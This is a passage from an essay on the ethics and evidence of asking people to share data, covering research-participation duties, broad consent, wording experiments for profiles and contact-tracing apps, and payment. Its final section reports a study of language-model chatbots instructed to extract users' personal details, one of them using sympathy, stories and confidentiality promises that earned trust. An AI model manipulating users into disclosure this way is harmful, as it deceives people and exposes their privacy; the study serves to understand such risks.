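One of their examples comes closer to a request that could appeal to duty. The Foodborne Chicago programme, which the city's health department launched in 2013, searched Twitter for complaints about food poisoning and invited some of the people who posted them to file a report. At least 40 per cent of the resulting inspections found violations of the health code. The people invited could see who wanted the report and why, and anyone who ate out in Chicago could benefit. But the department had searched people's posts without asking them.

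### When the recruiter gains from the answer

Even if people have a duty to contribute, it is a separate question whether an organisation that gains from their agreement may remind them of it.

Schaefer and colleagues think recruiters may appeal to a duty to take part. They suggest publicity modelled on campaigns that encourage people to vote, with slogans such as "do your part" replacing advertisements that call participants "everyday heroes". Praising participants as heroes implies that taking part goes beyond duty, which is the view they want to change. They would also let researchers use "moral encouragement" with individual patients, but only with care, because patients may fear that their doctor will abandon them if they refuse.

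Researchers also gain from recruitment, through publications and grants, so a recruiter's gain can't be enough to rule out a moral appeal. But it gives people a reason to ask whether the recruiter is meeting its own obligations. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moral Obligations For Thee But Not For Me?*, a blog post from an American advocacy group, objects that the supposed duty seems to presume a perfect world in which research serves only future patients. It describes a study in which reviewers at the US drug regulator saw signs of a cancer risk. One author's firm had received $800,000 from the company involved, and a former editor of the medical journal JAMA believed the authors hadn't wanted readers to notice the risk. A recruiter that invokes a duty to support public knowledge should at least publish what it learns, including results that could hurt its sales.

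Recruiters also ask for things that nobody owes them, as charities do, and this is usually fine. Łuków (2022), in *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research*, argues that some of these requests are wrong even when the act would be admirable. He says that a person's consent can justify carrying out a study on them, but not having asked them to take part. Urging people to perform acts of heroism or self-sacrifice may expect too much of them or put them under undue pressure, even if they are competent and know the risks. For example, a hospital may accept a kidney from a stranger who offers one, but a doctor would be wrong to go round the waiting room urging people to donate theirs.

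Sharing chats is rarely heroic, but letting contractors read a conversation could be a real sacrifice for a user who has told a chatbot about being abused. A standard appeal shown to every user does not account for this.

Łuków's own justification for recruiting participants depends on solidarity. People who value solidarity have an imperfect duty to help produce knowledge that everyone can use, so researchers may ask for their help but not demand it. This justification works only if society treats the knowledge as a public good. If the knowledge stays private, researchers could pay participants or share the benefits with them, but they could not appeal to solidarity.

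He is writing about research that deliberately exposes people to a risk of harm. A company that offers a fair price for something harmless needs less justification, so an AI developer that keeps the results to itself could still ask for data, as long as it presented the request as a trade.

### Undue influence and consent to unknown uses

In research ethics, *undue influence* is an offer or pressure that distorts a person's judgement about taking part. The usual worry is about money. Schaefer and colleagues, for instance, fear that a large payment could lead people to misunderstand a study's risks and burdens. A moral appeal could do the same if someone is so anxious to do the right thing that they skip the part about who will see their data.

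Influence can also be undue because the person depends on the one asking. This is why it mattered that Euroclot's staff told donors they could refuse without penalty. People who rely on a health chatbot may worry that refusing will make its answers worse, so the sentence "The app works the same either way" is one of the most important in the neutral version of the request.

An appeal can give someone a moral reason that changes their mind without being undue, but it becomes undue if it stops them from weighing the other reasons.

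With *broad consent*, people agree to future uses that nobody has specified. Biobanks find it attractive because years may pass between donation and research, and by then donors may be hard to reach. The ethical problem is that people can't weigh the risks of a study that nobody has described to them. Giesbertz and colleagues note that even a biobank that asks for explicit broad consent can't discuss everything researchers might one day do with a sample. If researchers later sequence the donor's whole genome, they may find disturbing information that also has implications for relatives. Giesbertz and colleagues would require researchers to go back to donors before sequencing. The Italian twins had more control, because they consented only to storage and researchers had to contact them again for every new use.

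Broad consent also weakens an appeal to duty. Schaefer and colleagues assume that an ethics committee has judged the study worthwhile and not too risky. A donor who gives broad consent doesn't know which studies will follow and must trust whoever approves them. An AI company that asks for chats "to improve our models" is making an equally open-ended request, usually without an outside body to approve each use.

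More explanation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Two doctors and a bioethics adviser spoke to Euroclot's participants face to face. Toccaceli and colleagues later sent all 181 participants a multiple-choice questionnaire, and 99 gave usable answers. About three-quarters of those 99 identified the study's method correctly, but only a third identified its aim. People who had volunteered after seeing publicity for the study did better than those recruited from a register of twins. The survey was small, and some of the answer options used technical language. Still, a pop-up that interrupts someone's task is unlikely to inform them better than a face-to-face conversation with doctors.

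Some bioethicists use the duty to take part as an argument for opt-out systems. If people ought to allow research on their leftover tissue, a hospital has some reason to include it unless they object. Giesbertz and colleagues observe that an opt-out system implies that allowing the research is the right thing to do, whereas an opt-in system makes it look extraordinary. They accept opt-out for most leftover tissue, but only if the hospital makes patients aware of it, informs them properly and gives them a real chance to object. Posters or leaflets in a waiting room aren't enough. They would still require opt-in for riskier or more controversial research, for sensitive tissue such as eggs and sperm, and for some vulnerable patients.

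On this reasoning, an AI company that turns training on by default implies that users ought to contribute, whatever the setting's wording. The company therefore needs to defend that claim even if it never explicitly appeals to them.

### Gifts that earn money

Recruiters often describe a contribution as a gift. Ochieng and colleagues contrast two ideas of a gift. Richard Titmuss's account of blood donation has led many people to think of a gift as something given freely, with no expectation of return. In the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's earlier account, the person who receives a gift has to give something back. A company can benefit from both ideas at once, because it needn't pay for a free gift and can give small presents of its own to make people feel that they owe it more.

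Anna Harris, Wyatt and Kelly (2012), in *The Gift of Spit (and the Obligation to Return It)*, found this mixture at 23andMe, a company that sells genetic tests to the public. They analysed the company's website, consent forms, blog posts, patent applications and other material from the summer of 2011. Customers paid for a test and posted a saliva sample. Later, a pop-up at log-in invited them to join the company's research. In June 2011 the company reported that more than three-quarters of its 100,000 customers had agreed to take part.

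The customers' relationship with the company began as a purchase and became an exchange of gifts. Customers contributed their genetic data and answered surveys about their health and habits. In return they received research findings, thanks in published articles, and badges that marked them as "research pioneers". By signing the consent form, they gave up any claim to a share of the profits. Harris and colleagues argue that the language of gifts drew attention away from the unpaid work customers were doing to build a valuable database. They also noticed that the company's vocabulary depended on its audience. The company called participants collaborators and advisers on its website, but its staff described them in a research article as "our recontactable cohort".

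The researchers didn't interview customers, so the study shows how 23andMe presented the exchange but not how customers understood it. Some customers may have known that the company hoped to profit and still been glad to help it study Parkinson's disease. The company had published three research articles, two in an open-access journal, so part of what customers helped to create was a public good in Schaefer and colleagues' sense. The rest was a private asset, which came up for sale when the company went bankrupt in 2025. It is fair to call what customers contributed to public knowledge a "gift", but misleading to use the word for what they gave the company.

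### Who checks the wording

Before a study begins, medical researchers usually have to send its plan, consent form and recruitment material to an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. The committee treats recruitment letters and advertisements as the start of the consent process. It checks for exaggerated benefits, missing risks and undue pressure, and can require changes before any potential participant sees the text.

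Some studies give participants a say as well. Children of the 90s has followed people born in and around Bristol in 1991 and 1992 since before they were born. Ochieng and colleagues describe its advisory panel of participants, which meets six times a year and comments on study designs and the project's communications. Participants also sit beside clinicians, researchers and legal experts on its ethics and law committee, which can reject a proposal or recommend changes. To interview participants for their own research, Ochieng and colleagues asked the panel for advice on their design and documents, then obtained the committee's approval.

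No independent committee has to approve the text of a pop-up in a commercial product before users see it. The company's lawyers may check the text, and a regulator may object to it afterwards.

Whether people get this protection often depends on what an organisation calls its work, even when the data is the same. According to Harris and colleagues, 23andMe asked for informed consent before using customers' data in its published research. But it used the combined genetic data of all its customers, including those who hadn't consented to research, to run internal checks and develop new products.

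An AI company could voluntarily set up a similar committee, include users among its members and give it the power to reject requests. It could read a pop-up in advance, as it would a leaflet. If a chatbot writes its own appeals, the committee would have to review the company's instructions to the model and regularly read samples of its messages to users.

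## Experiments on the wording of data requests

Researchers test whether an appeal changes what people do by randomly assigning them different versions of the same request. Because the assignment is random, if one group agrees much more often than another, the wording is probably the reason. Researchers have done this with requests for profile details, social media histories, app installations and tracking permissions. Most of the requests came from universities, health authorities or nonprofits. No experiment described here tested a company's request to train a commercial model on its users' chats, so applying the results to AI products relies partly on analogy.

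### A sentence about the whole community

openHPI is a nonprofit German platform that offers free online courses in computing. It uses personal data partly to adapt its teaching to different learners, so a user who fills in a profile may help other users too. Between September 2019 and February 2020, researchers working with the platform tested three versions of a pop-up in four of its courses.

Every version of the reminder announced that openHPI had updated its profile categories and said "Please take a moment to complete your profile." One group saw only this reminder. A second group also read that their information would help openHPI improve its free courses and "the learning experience for the whole openHPI community". A third group read the same appeal and an assurance that other users could not see the profile and that openHPI would use the data only for research and to improve the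 platform. Each group had more than 2,000 people, all still active in the second week of their course.

The profile had 11 optional fields, such as gender, employer and level of education. Before the pop-up, the average user had filled in 2.6 of them, and about half had filled in none. Two weeks later, profiles were 5.3 per cent fuller among users who had read the community sentence than among those who had seen only the reminder. With the privacy assurance, the difference was 6.4 per cent. These are gains of 0.18 and 0.22 of a field, or about one extra field for every five users. The difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the privacy assurance added anything.

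In the group that read both extra passages, the average rose from 2.5 fields to 4.0, but the appeal's extra wording accounted for only about 0.2 of that rise. The reminder probably produced most of the rest, although its exact effect is unknown because every user in the experiment saw a pop-up of some kind.

The appeal had a clearer effect on sensitive information. Raters who didn't know which group was which had judged the employer, education, work experience and job position fields to be especially private. Users who saw either version of the appeal were 2.3 percentage points more likely than the reminder group to have filled in at least one of these four fields. The less private fields showed no such difference.

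The appeal also reduced clicks. In the reminder group, 72 per cent followed the pop-up's link to the profile, compared with 67 or 68 per cent in the other groups. The researchers suspect that the longer text put some people off before they reached the link. Those who did click filled in more, so counting only clicks would have made the appeal look counterproductive.

After the pop-ups, the profiles also described a more varied group of people. In the group that saw the privacy assurance, for example, the share of women among users who gave their gender rose by 2.4 percentage points. This could matter more than the extra fields to a platform that wants to serve all its users. But the profiles shifted in the same direction in all three groups, so the reminder may also explain much of this change.

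openHPI is a favourable setting for an appeal to community. The courses are free, the platform makes no profit from the data, and the people who would benefit are fellow learners. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to profit-seeking firms that advertise their privacy standards.

### Larger benefits and harder requests

The openHPI appeal didn't tell users when the improvements would come. To test whether timing matters, Hartl and Schnurr (2025), in *Encouraging Data Donations*, asked a representative UK sample if they would donate personal data. People were more willing when the request stressed an immediate benefit to society, and less willing when it asked for broad consent. Cues about what other people do had no significant effect. People who felt a stronger social duty, a motive also found in surveys, were more willing to donate.

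These participants seem to have shared bioethicists' doubts about broad consent. Judging by Hartl and Schnurr's results, a developer with a specific use in mind for users' chats could expect more people to agree to share them if it named that use and said who would soon benefit than if it asked for chats "to improve our models".

*Frame and Motivate* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) tested two appeals with more than 2,000 German users of YouTube, Instagram or LinkedIn. The researchers asked participants to request a copy of the data that a platform held about them, which European law entitles them to, and to share it. Some participants read about the good that donating would do, and others about what they would gain personally. Neither appeal significantly changed how many people were willing to donate or how many did.

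*Frame and Motivate* also compared two kinds of invitation. One described the study as a web survey and mentioned data donation only later, while the other called it a data donation study from the start. Mentioning data donation from the start led more people to begin the study but didn't significantly change donation rates. Researchers who delay the request for fear of putting people off may therefore gain nothing by it.

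The German study makes it unlikely that appeals have a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If 1,000 people see each of two appeals and a quarter of them donate, chance alone will quite often produce a gap of three percentage points between the groups. An appeal that raised donations by 5 per cent, as the community sentence did for openHPI's profile fields, would lift the rate from 25 per cent to just over 26, and a study of this size would probably miss it.

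*The Social Dilemma of Big Data* (Hillebrand and Hornuf, 2021) tested whether an appeal works better when the promised good is greater. The study recruited 1,696 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants imagined being able to upload personal data anonymously to a database that would power a digital assistant. In half of the scenarios, the assistant would help people live in a more environmentally friendly way, and in the other half it would help them stay healthy. Participants rated how inclined they were to contribute on a slider from 1 to 100.

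The researchers varied the size of the benefit. Some participants read that the assistant would cut each user's carbon emissions by 10 per cent, the equivalent of planting 88 trees a year. Others read 30 or 50 per cent, the latter equivalent to 440 trees. In the health scenario, the assistant would spare each user one, three or five days of illness a year. Average willingness was about 54 whatever the size of the benefit.

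Participants were less willing to share data when the risk of a leak was higher, but they barely distinguished between a 10 and a 20 per cent chance. Willingness averaged 57.6 out of 100 when the chance was tiny, and between 52 and 53 at the two higher levels. (The instructions described the tiny risk inconsistently, as 0.001 per cent and as one person in 1,000.) Participants were also more willing to give data to a university or a government agency than to a large technology company, although the gap was only about four points.

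Participants may have cared how much good their data does but been unable to judge whether the stated benefit was large. When asked to rate the assistant's impact, people who had read about a 50 per cent benefit didn't rate it higher than people who had read about 10 per cent. Each participant saw only one figure and had nothing to compare it with. A company that tries to be honest by publishing only the size of an effect may therefore leave users no better able to judge whether the effect is large. It would need to add a comparison, such as how much the product would improve without their data.

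### Appeals for pandemic apps

In 2020 and 2021, governments had to persuade millions of people to install contact-tracing apps. Most of these apps used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, so that if a user later tested positive for COVID-19, the app could warn people who had been close by. Installing one gave the user some protection, but most of the benefit went to others, and the apps worked well only if many people installed them. Health authorities therefore had good reason to appeal to people's concern for their community, and researchers could test such appeals on a very large scale.

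*Field Evidence of the Effects of Privacy, Data Transparency, and Pro-social Appeals* (Dooley, Turjeman and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment conducted with the state of Louisiana, which ran 14 online advertisements for the state's COVID exposure notification app in February 2021. Half opened with "Reduce COVID infections", an appeal to the common good, and half with "Get notified of COVID exposure", an appeal to the reader's own interest. Google displayed the advertisements 7,010,271 times, and people clicked on them 28,026 times.

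The common-good advertisements drew 458 clicks per 100,000 displays, and the others drew 341. That increase of about a third is far too large to be chance given the number of displays, though it amounts to roughly one extra click per 850 displays. The researchers could not see how many of the people who clicked then installed the app.

Besides naming different beneficiaries, the two openings describe different outcomes, since one is about making something bad rarer and the other is about receiving bad news. Some of the difference in response may come from that contrast rather than from altruism. Dooley and colleagues also suggest that people may respond best to a message that is honest about what the product is mainly for. If so, the same wording might do worse for a product that mainly benefits its maker.

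Most of the advertisements included a statement about privacy. Common-good advertisements got more clicks if they also said that the app worked "without harming your privacy", that users controlled the data they shared, or that data stayed on the phone. These statements raised the odds of a click by 11 to 20 per cent. Privacy statements did not help advertisements that appealed to self-interest in the same way, and the technical one, "App data stays on your device", cut their odds of a click by 38 per cent.

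Some advertisements also explained what the app collected: "The app uses information about who you have been near." This explanation lowered the odds of a click by about 9 per cent when the advertisement appealed to the common good, and raised them by about 8 per cent when it appealed to self-interest. A plain account of the data apparently put off readers who had just thought about helping their community. An organisation that kept whichever advertisement got the most clicks would therefore pair the moral appeal with a reassurance and leave out the explanation, which Klenk would count as careless influence.

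Dooley and colleagues did not test the explanation of data collection on its own. They always showed it with a privacy statement, because they wanted people to adopt the app and worried that some messages would discourage them.

*Effect of Nudges on Downloads of COVID-19 Exposure Notification Apps* (Sharif, Dixon and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Pennsylvania that found a larger difference, but under only one condition. The researchers sent one email each to 39,937 members of a health insurer. Half of the emails said the state's app could help recipients avoid unknowingly spreading the virus to friends, family and the wider community. The other half said it could help them find out when to get tested and how to get care. Some emails in each half also said "Over 650 000 Pennsylvanians have already downloaded the app!" About 42 per cent of people opened the email, whichever version they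 received.

| Email wording | People who opened it | People who clicked the download link | Share of openers who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to others | 4,214 | 744 | 17.7% |
| Benefit to others, with number of downloads | 4,211 | 355 | 8.4% |
| Benefit to the recipient | 4,246 | 380 | 8.9% |
| Benefit to the recipient, with number of downloads | 4,232 | 353 | 8.3% |

The percentages here are calculated from the trial's counts. The article's text gives higher percentages for the three less successful emails, which understates the best email's advantage.

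The appeal to help others doubled the click rate when it stood alone, but made no difference when the email also mentioned how many people already had the app. Sharif and colleagues suggest that people who think of the app as a group effort may feel less needed when they hear that hundreds of thousands have already joined. Together with Hartl and Schnurr's result, this gives reason to doubt that telling users "everyone else is sharing" will reliably bring in more data. Like the Louisiana study, the trial measured clicks, not installations.

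A German trial by Munzert and colleagues, summarised by Dooley and colleagues, used data from people's phones to measure whether they installed Germany's app. The researchers showed a video to members of a survey panel who had agreed to have their digital behaviour tracked. The video combined an appeal to the common good with information about how the app worked and protected privacy. It had no detectable effect on who installed the app. Critics have pointed out that the sample was limited, that people who join such panels are unusual, and that a video in the middle of a survey is unlike a normal prompt to install something. The trial also can't isolate the effect of the appeal, because the video mixed several messages. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that people who click on an advertisement appealing to the common good will go on to install the app.

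In June 2020, before Ireland launched its Covid contact-tracing app, researchers working for the Department of Health recruited 1,236 people to try different versions on their own phones, and 821 managed to download one. Some versions presented the app as a way for life to return safely to normal, and others as a way for everyone to play their part against the virus. Both messages mention a shared benefit, so comparing them can't show whether an appeal to others works better than an appeal to self-interest.

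The more useful comparison was between the developers' basic privacy information and a version with extra assurances in bold type. On seven-point scales, the assurances raised trust from 5.7 to 5.9 and reduced concern about privacy from 3.1 to 2.9. Among people who had switched on contact tracing, 89 per cent of those who saw the assurances said they had given a phone number for a follow-up call, compared with 84 per cent of the rest. The government used the finding in the final version of the app.

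### Prompts for permission

Apps ask for permission far more often than for donations, usually in a small box with two buttons. Researchers have tested several ways of wording these boxes. The benefits mentioned are almost always the user's own, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about moral appeals, but they show what happens when an app tries to persuade people to agree.

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Apple fixes the layout and buttons of the request, and the developer may add a line of explanation. DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell (2021), in *Ask App Not to Track*, examined the 200 most popular free apps and found 91 that asked for permission. About half of these used positive language, claiming that tracking would bring better advertisements or a better experience. The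 researchers then built a news app, had 950 people install it, and showed each person one of nine versions of the request.

Framing had no significant effect. Of the people who read that tracking would improve their experience, 42.3 per cent allowed it, compared with 42.2 per cent of those who read that refusing would make the advertisements less relevant. The share was slightly higher with a neutral wording. It did not rise when users were warned that they might have to pay for the app if they refused, or when an extra page prepared them for the request.

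The purpose of the request did affect consent. Half of the participants agreed when the app would use their data to show them better articles, but only 36 per cent did when it would share the data with partners for advertising elsewhere. Users seem to have paid attention to the facts in the request and ignored the tone. DeGiulio and colleagues attribute this to Apple's standard format, which leaves developers little room for persuasion. With only about 105 people per version, however, they could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

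Tone had more influence when the request was less familiar. In *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour*, Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2023) asked 848 people in the UK to imagine installing a navigation app. Participants saw a mock-up in which the app asked for access to their location, camera or stored files. The app made the request alone, added that accepting would "enhance your user experience", or added that declining would "deteriorate" it.

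More than 90 per cent of people shared their location whatever the wording, presumably because a navigation app obviously needs it. For stored files, where the need is less obvious, 57 per cent agreed after the warning, 43 per cent after the bare request and 31 per cent after the positive message. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the warning and the positive message remained significant. The order was the same for the camera, but the differences could have been due to chance.

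Participants rated the request for files as less trustworthy when the positive message promised them a better experience, and this loss of trust accounted for the lower rate of agreement. A company that adds a cheerful sentence about helping everyone could cause the same distrust if users can't see why it needs the data. The warning's success is more worrying, because the warning told people almost nothing about what would go wrong and appears to have worked best when they least understood the request.

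### Paying people instead

A company can offer money for data as well as appeal to duty, community or science, but the two approaches may interfere with each other. Someone who would gladly help for nothing may lose interest when offered payment, because accepting it makes the act feel less generous. Economists call this *crowding out*. In an earlier study of genetic data, payment weakened people's own motivation to disclose it to hospitals.

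In *Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing*, Fast and Schnurr (2025) looked for this effect with Germany's contact-tracing app. They ran online sessions with students at the University of Passau in the summer of 2020, and their main analysis covers 173 who had a suitable phone and had not yet installed the app. They offered some students nothing and others €10 for installing it. Another group would get €10 only if they kept contact tracing switched on for at least 12 of the next 14 days. The rest could either keep €10 or send it to a charity. Students used a webcam or a screenshot to prove that they had installed the app.

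Students who could earn €10 immediately were 66 percentage points more likely to install the app than students who got nothing. After two weeks, 19 per cent of the unpaid group were running the app and sharing data, compared with about twice that share of those paid at once and 58 per cent of those whose payment depended on keeping the app active.

The researchers found no sign of crowding out. If payment had deterred some students by making the act feel less generous, the option to donate the money to charity should have increased installations, but it didn't. Only 12 per cent of the students who had that option donated the money.

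Fast and Schnurr explain this with other economists' distinction between two motives for doing good. Some people want to stand out as unusually generous, which is harder if they are paid. Others mainly want to avoid looking worse than everybody else, and payment doesn't interfere with that. Giving genetic data may belong with the first motive and installing a contact-tracing app with the second. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it. If it is right, some people who help during a public campaign do so because refusing would look bad, which is the motive that moral pressure relies on.

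Eight months later, the advantage of paying had mostly gone. The app was still sharing data for 17 per cent of the unpaid students, 20 per cent of those paid at once and 29 per cent of those paid for keeping it active. With only 35 to 52 students in each group, these differences could be due to chance. Among students who had installed the app, about two in five of the unpaid had stopped sharing data, compared with almost four in five of those paid at once. Payment brought in people who cared less about the purpose, and many of them left once they had been paid. The unpaid installers had described themselves as more altruistic.

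None of these experiments compared a moral appeal with cash for the same request, so the two can only be compared loosely. *Willingness to share data* (Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) comes closest in scope. It varied several features of a data request in an online experiment with more than 20,000 people, and found that the purpose of the data and the type of compensation both affected willingness to share. A €10 incentive roughly doubled or tripled the number of active users after two weeks, while openHPI's sentence about community added an average of a fifth of a completed field per person. However, a company can show an appeal to a million users for only the cost of writing it.

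### Clicks, intentions and effort

In these studies, the wording of a request affected clicks more readily than it affected actions that take more effort. Appeals to the common good raised clicks by a third in Louisiana and doubled them for one email in Pennsylvania. Appeals made no detectable difference in Germany, where people had to either install an app or get their data from a platform and hand it over.

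A simple model explains why this might happen. Suppose someone agrees when their motivation *m* is greater than the burden *c* of agreeing, which includes effort and loss of privacy. An appeal adds a small amount *s* to their motivation. It changes the decision only for people who were just short of agreeing, those with *c* − *s* < *m* ≤ *c*. When agreeing takes one tap, many people may be that close. When it takes an hour, most people who refuse have too little motivation for one sentence to change their decision. Ten euros is a much larger *s*, so it changes more decisions, but when the money stops, motivation drops back while the burden continues.

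openHPI fits this model reasonably well, since filling in a field takes seconds and the appeal had a small effect on it. The model is still a conjecture. The studies differ in country, year, audience and wording, and nobody has yet tested one appeal on both an easy and a difficult version of the same request.

Donating data from a platform is difficult. Participants ask the platform for their data, usually choosing what to include, the file format and the period, then download the files when they are ready and pass them on to the researchers (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, 2024). Of more than 900 German Facebook users in that study, about 80 per cent were willing to donate, but only around a third of them succeeded. When researchers ask for data at the end of a survey, donation rates typically stay below 25 per cent (Rodewald and colleagues,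 *Can't get enough data?*, 2025).

Intentions are also unreliable when the task is easy. Fast and Schnurr described the contact-tracing app to 94 further students and asked whether they would install it, without giving them the chance to do so. The share who said yes was 2.3 times the share who installed it when given the same description and no payment. Saying yes to a hypothetical good deed takes no effort and makes a person look considerate. An appeal to duty could widen the gap between what people say and do by reminding them which answer looks good. The appeal may then seem to work in an experiment that measures only willingness, but have no effect when people have to act.

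People also approve of requests that they would turn down. In *Asking for Traces*, an experiment with 3,821 members of a German survey panel, participants rated the general acceptability of requests for personal data higher than their own willingness to comply. Public approval of data donation therefore doesn't show that a company's users want to donate.

However, some people who fail to follow through are sincere but get stuck when they try. In *Can tailored recruitment messaging increase digital trace data donation compliance?*, de León, Votta and colleagues (2026) asked 5,595 people to donate data, then sent those who refused messages addressing worries such as a lack of digital skills. Of those who had refused, 5 per cent now agreed to donate and 28 per cent agreed to let the researchers contact them again. People who doubted their digital skills were among those who responded best. Clear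 instructions would help them more than reminders of the good they could do.

Giving permission to train on chats takes much less effort than any of these donations. It takes one tap, or nothing if the setting is on by default, and any harm to privacy is uncertain and would come later. In the model's terms, *c* feels small when users decide, so many may be close enough to agreeing that one sentence could persuade them. The German donation studies are therefore weak evidence that moral wording on a chatbot's consent screen would be harmless.

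### Whether people understood, and whether they regretted it

Nearly all these experiments judge a wording by how many people agreed. That rate doesn't distinguish people who understood the request and were glad to help from people who misread it or agreed just to dismiss it. The main result therefore can't show whether a wording did well by informing people or by misleading them.

Ireland's pre-test is an exception because it measured both perceived and actual understanding. People who saw the extra privacy assurances rated their understanding of what data the app processed at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.4 among people who hadn't seen them. But they did no better when they answered questions about it. On the question about personal data, they scored 66 per cent and the others scored 70, a gap that may be due to chance. The added confidence is harmless if the app deserves it, as a government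 app with strong privacy protection may well do, but the same bold type would presumably have the same effect for a company that didn't deserve it.

Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues asked participants whether they felt sufficiently informed to decide about the navigation app's request. The framing had no significant effect on their answers, even for stored files, where it appeared to influence what they did. Accepting the request was associated with trusting it, but not with feeling informed. Asking users whether they felt informed would therefore not have revealed any influence the wording had on them.

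Discomfort is also easy to miss. Some 68 per cent of the people who tried DeGiulio and colleagues' news app said that tracking made them somewhat or very uncomfortable, yet more than 40 per cent allowed it. The two groups must overlap, so at least roughly one participant in ten allowed tracking despite being uncomfortable with it. The researchers found no differences between wordings in how satisfied people were with the choice they had been given, but they didn't ask whether anyone wished they had chosen differently.

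The closest thing to a measure of regret comes from the students in Passau who stopped using the contact-tracing app. Twenty-four complained that they had to keep Bluetooth on all the time, and 20 said the app had brought them little or no benefit. They had learned something about its drawbacks and benefits that they hadn't appreciated when they agreed, and they could respond by deleting it. Someone who has let a company train a model on their chats has no obvious sign of a drawback, such as a flat battery, and usually can't withdraw what the model has already learned.

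The experiments also didn't measure how the appeals affected people who refused. An appeal that persuades one user in 20 may make the other 19 feel selfish. In the charity experiments near Chicago, flyers let people opt out of being asked. None of these experiments offered that option, so their results can't be used to separate willing donors from reluctant ones.

A company could fill some of these gaps with a simple experiment. It could show some users a neutral request and others a moral appeal, then ask those who agreed a few questions about who would receive their data and for what purpose. A week later, before using any of the data, it could offer everyone who had agreed an equally easy choice between confirming and withdrawing. If the moral appeal led 500 more people to agree than the neutral request did, but also led 450 more to withdraw, most of the apparent gain would have come from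 people who preferred not to share their data once they had time to think.

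## Experiments in which a chatbot does the asking

In the experiments on wording, everyone in a group read the same short text. When a chatbot makes the request, users also respond to the conversation around it, including any help or sympathy they have just received. Researchers have tested chatbots that ask for personal details, charitable gifts and a few more minutes of the user's time. A limited search for 2025 or 2026 experiments in which a model asks for data or feedback for the good of others found none, so the evidence on such requests is indirect.

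In an experiment published in 2000, Moon found that people disclosed more about themselves to a computer after it had shared information about itself. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reports that later studies found the same with chatbots, but that the benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate.

### Four ways of asking for personal details

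In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to talk with one of 12 chatbots. The researchers made the chatbots by giving each of three freely downloadable language models four different sets of instructions. Participants had all used AI chatbots before and could talk about whatever they liked. They knew only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

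| Version | What the chatbot did | Personal details collected | Signs of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted and answered questions, with no instruction to collect anything | Almost none | Few people reported giving false details |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details at every turn | The most, level with user-benefit | Discomfort in 34% of conversations |
| User-benefit | Answered the user's request, then asked for details | The most, level with direct | Discomfort in 19% of conversations |
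| Reciprocal | Did the same, but added sympathy, reassurance, short stories about other people and promises of confidentiality | Fewer than direct or user-benefit, more than benign | No reported discomfort; few people reported giving false details |

People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country. They revealed more sensitive facts, such as health conditions and income, less often.

The benign version rarely asked for data, so the gap between it and the other three mainly reflects people's willingness to answer questions rather than the effect of clever techniques. Comparing those three with each other tests technique better, because they asked about equally often. Of the three, the most sympathetic version collected the fewest details.

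The researchers had expected the user-benefit version to collect the most, since people often trade privacy for something useful. It did no better than the direct version, perhaps because the two behaved alike. In 54 per cent of its conversations, the direct version helped the user before asking for details, although nobody had instructed it to.

Sympathy made a bigger difference to whether people told the truth. Participants more often reported giving false or incomplete details to the direct and user-benefit versions than to the reciprocal one. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of these reports against what participants had already told the recruitment website, and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked with the direct or user-benefit version, four with the reciprocal version and three with the benign one. The totals for each version include invented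 details, so the trial doesn't show which version collected the largest number of true details.

Participants trusted the reciprocal version about as much as the benign one, and found its questions about as relevant and justified. They rated it less risky to their privacy than the direct and user-benefit versions. A company that judged its chatbot by complaints or trust ratings would therefore have seen little wrong with the reciprocal version, although its instructions were to collect personal details at every opportunity.

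The conversations suggest why people reacted so differently. One participant asked the user-benefit version for advice about changing jobs and expected questions about their skills, but it asked for their name and age. People who talked with the direct version complained of abrupt questions, and one said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The reciprocal version usually asked about what the user had just brought up, so its questions seemed like part of the help.

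Sympathy may not explain the whole effect, because the reciprocal version combined a warm tone with stories, relevant questions and promises of confidentiality, and the trial can't separate their effects. A few participants found the stories inauthentic, but none complained about the supportive tone. The promises differ in kind from the other elements because they are factual claims. If a company made them while allowing contractors to read the chats, it would be lying to its users, and the lie might explain much of their trust.

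The trial's main limit here is that no version appealed to duty, community or science, or told users that their answers would help anyone else. The trial is evidence about social technique, and prosocial framing could work differently. It might make people more suspicious by drawing attention to whoever wants the data. Or it might provide the justification that the direct version's questions lacked, and people might then answer more truthfully whether or not the stated purpose was real.

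The largest of the three models collected the most information, partly by asking several questions in quick succession. People noticed that it asked for too much, but didn't rate it as riskier or less trustworthy than the smaller models. All three are much less capable than current assistants, which can probably fit their questions into a conversation more smoothly.

### The same request on a form

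Zhan and colleagues also wanted to know how many people would give such details without a conversation. They showed 50 new participants a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for optional personal details. The first page had two buttons, "Provide Data" and "Continue Without". Only 12 people, or 24 per cent, gave any details. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false information.

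By contrast, more than 90 per cent of people disclosed something to the chatbots that asked for details. The exact figures come from the two most successful of the 12 chatbots, both of which used the largest model. With the user-benefit version, 39 of 40 people disclosed something, and people answered 84 per cent of its explicit questions. With the reciprocal version, the figures were 40 of 43 and 88 per cent.

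This comparison is less well controlled than the main trial. The researchers recruited the form group separately and compared it only with the chatbots that had done best. The form also asked for details before anyone had received help. Someone who mentions their job while asking for career advice counts as having disclosed it, even if they would never have entered it in a form.

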